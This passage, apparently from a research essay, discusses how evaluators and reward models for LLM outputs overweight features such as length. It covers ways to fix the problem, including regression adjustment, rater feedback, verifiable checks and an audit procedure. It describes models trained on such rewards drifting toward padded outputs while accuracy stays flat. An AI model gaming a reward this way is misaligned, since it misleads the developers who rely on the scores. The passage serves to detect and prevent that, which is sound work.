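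A developer who has data on outcomes can find the best weights in the second row by regressing accuracy on the score and length together, instead of guessing how much to subtract. Without such data, the developer can still work out what must be true for the subtraction to help. In the Team Dynamics study, ratings correlated at 0.19 with accuracy and at 0.53 with length. Subtracting the part of the ratings that length predicts would improve them only if length correlated with accuracy at less than about 0.05.

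Adjustment also changes what the score measures. Spangher and colleagues removed the influence of length, topic and similar variables from their preference data, and note that a model fitted afterwards predicts which text people choose when the texts are alike in those respects. Its score therefore does not measure whether a reader would prefer a long memo to a short one when length affects the choice.

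### Changing the raters' task

Developers could also collect better scores in the first place, for example by asking raters about each feature separately and combining their answers with a regression. This would have helped Einhorn's physicians, whose codes for individual features were more useful than their overall ratings. It helps less if one impression influences every answer. Readers at NeurIPS gave padded reviews higher marks even for understanding the paper, so a question like "Is the confidence justified?" may be subject to the same bias as an overall rating. A question like "Does the writer state flatly that the event will happen?" leaves less room for that bias.

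Clearer instructions are another option. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) developed a way to write them for LLM judges. They had a reasoning model rate texts that people had already rated, and kept its reasoning only when its rating matched the human one. Another model then condensed this reasoning into step-by-step instructions and a detailed description of each point on the scale. With the new instructions, LLM judges agreed more closely with people and with one another.

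Better agreement with human ratings doesn't imply better weights, however. If people gave a long, weak text a 5, the method keeps whatever reasoning leads to a 5, so the instructions may recommend length. The method could select for accuracy if researchers kept the reasoning that matched outcomes instead of ratings, although a single outcome would be a noisy test of reasoning.

Raters can also learn from feedback. Karelaia and Hogarth compared three kinds:

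- Outcome feedback: how each case turned out.
- Cognitive feedback: the weights that the raters themselves have been using.
- Task information: how the features actually relate to the criterion.

In 163 tasks with data from before and after practice, the product of matching and consistency, $G R_s$, rose by 0.20 on average. It rose by 0.35 where people received task information and by 0.28 where they received no feedback. This comparison is rough because the groups started from different levels, but task information still had a clear effect after the researchers controlled for starting level and other differences. They found no evidence that outcome or cognitive feedback helped. The evidence for task information is good but incomplete, because they don't report a corresponding effect on achievement itself.

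It makes sense that raters learn so little from outcomes. Suppose a feature correlates with the accuracy of single forecasts at −0.1. A rater would need nearly 400 resolved forecasts before the margin of error on that correlation was as small as the correlation itself, while also tracking every other feature. Earlier studies cited by Karelaia and Hogarth found that outcome feedback helped in simple tasks with two features but not in complex, uncertain ones. A rater given task information can instead read the result of thousands of forecasts in one sentence.

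The ACE raters had a checklist of what to look for, but it didn't include how much each item mattered. Task information for them might include that length is almost no guide to the quality of a single forecast, that facts matter less than they seem to, and that flat predictions tend to go with worse forecasts. A simple trial could give these three points to half of a group of raters and compare how well each half's ratings track accuracy. Adding cognitive feedback to the task information might help, since people who don't realise that they reward length have little reason to stop, but that is a guess.

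### When to replace the judgment

Where a program can check the answer, a developer should usually use it. Running code against good tests judges it better than any reweighting of style features could. But the program has to check the quality the developer cares about. On the mathematics site that Spangher and colleagues studied, automatic checks for correct formulas barely predicted which answers the askers had accepted. At best, the checks scored an accepted answer above another about 55% of the time, compared with 65 to 66% for written criteria such as whether every inference was justified. Acceptance and correct formulas are different criteria, so the checks may still have detected errors well.

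Many tasks are partly checkable. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, combines a check of the final answer with a rubric:

$$R=\alpha R_{\text{ans}}+(1-\alpha)R_{\text{rub}}$$

Both parts run from 0 to 1. Leaving aside the method's extra rule for serious errors, a right answer is sure to outscore a wrong one only if $\alpha$ is above one half. Below that, a wrong answer with an impressive explanation can beat a right one with a poor explanation, and the rubric's weights matter a great deal.

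Forecasts can be judged by outcomes instead of ratings, but one outcome is not enough. If the two forecasters in the budget example answered many independent questions, each with a true chance of two in three, it would take a little over 40 questions before the average gap between them was twice its standard error. A regular forecaster or a model under test can answer that many, and a proper scoring rule can then also train the model to state its confidence honestly. A company judging a single memo about a merger has no such record and has to rely on the text.

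Replacing raters with a model of their own past ratings is a weaker substitute. Karelaia and Hogarth found that this improves accuracy most when people are given the feature values instead of working them out, and when they have little expertise and no chance to learn. People who rate rationales have to find the features themselves, so the improvement would probably be smaller for them.

### An audit

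The following procedure tests an evaluator before and during its use as a reward.

1. Choose the criterion and write it down. "Good reasoning" is too vague. For forecasts, the criterion might be the Brier score relative to the crowd. Decide also whether the evaluator will only rank texts or will train a model.

2. Score the features. Collect texts with known outcomes, and measure length along with the patterns that might matter, including ones that raters are likely to overlook, such as flat certainty. Give the scoring model only what the evaluator will see, so that the comparison is fair. Have a second model score a sample, to see how noisy the scores are.

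3. Fit both regressions on the same texts and the same standardised features, one to predict the criterion and one to predict the evaluator's scores. Keep all the texts on one question on the same side of any split. With single forecasts as outcomes, a margin of error of ±0.02 on each weight takes about 10,000 texts, and more if the features are correlated. With fewer texts, group related features or average over forecasters.

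4. Compare the weights. Divide each set by the sum of its absolute values and look for large differences, especially features with a large weight in one regression and almost none in the other. For an evaluator that ranks existing texts, $G$ shows how much the differences matter. For a reward, use the cosine as well, because training can separate features that usually occur together.

5. Test the suspicious features with counterfactual pairs. As Bharadwaj and colleagues did, compare two rewritten versions of each text, one with the feature added and one with it removed again. With 100 pairs, the margin of error on how often the evaluator prefers one version is about 10 percentage points, and with 400 it is about 5. For features that should count, also delete the supporting evidence and check that the score falls.

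6. Track the features during training. At regular intervals, record the average of each feature in the model's outputs, in standard deviations of the base model's outputs, and measure the criterion on questions with known answers that played no part in the reward. If length rises by a full standard deviation while accuracy stays flat, stop and return to step 3 with the new outputs, because weights fitted to the old texts may no longer hold for the new ones.
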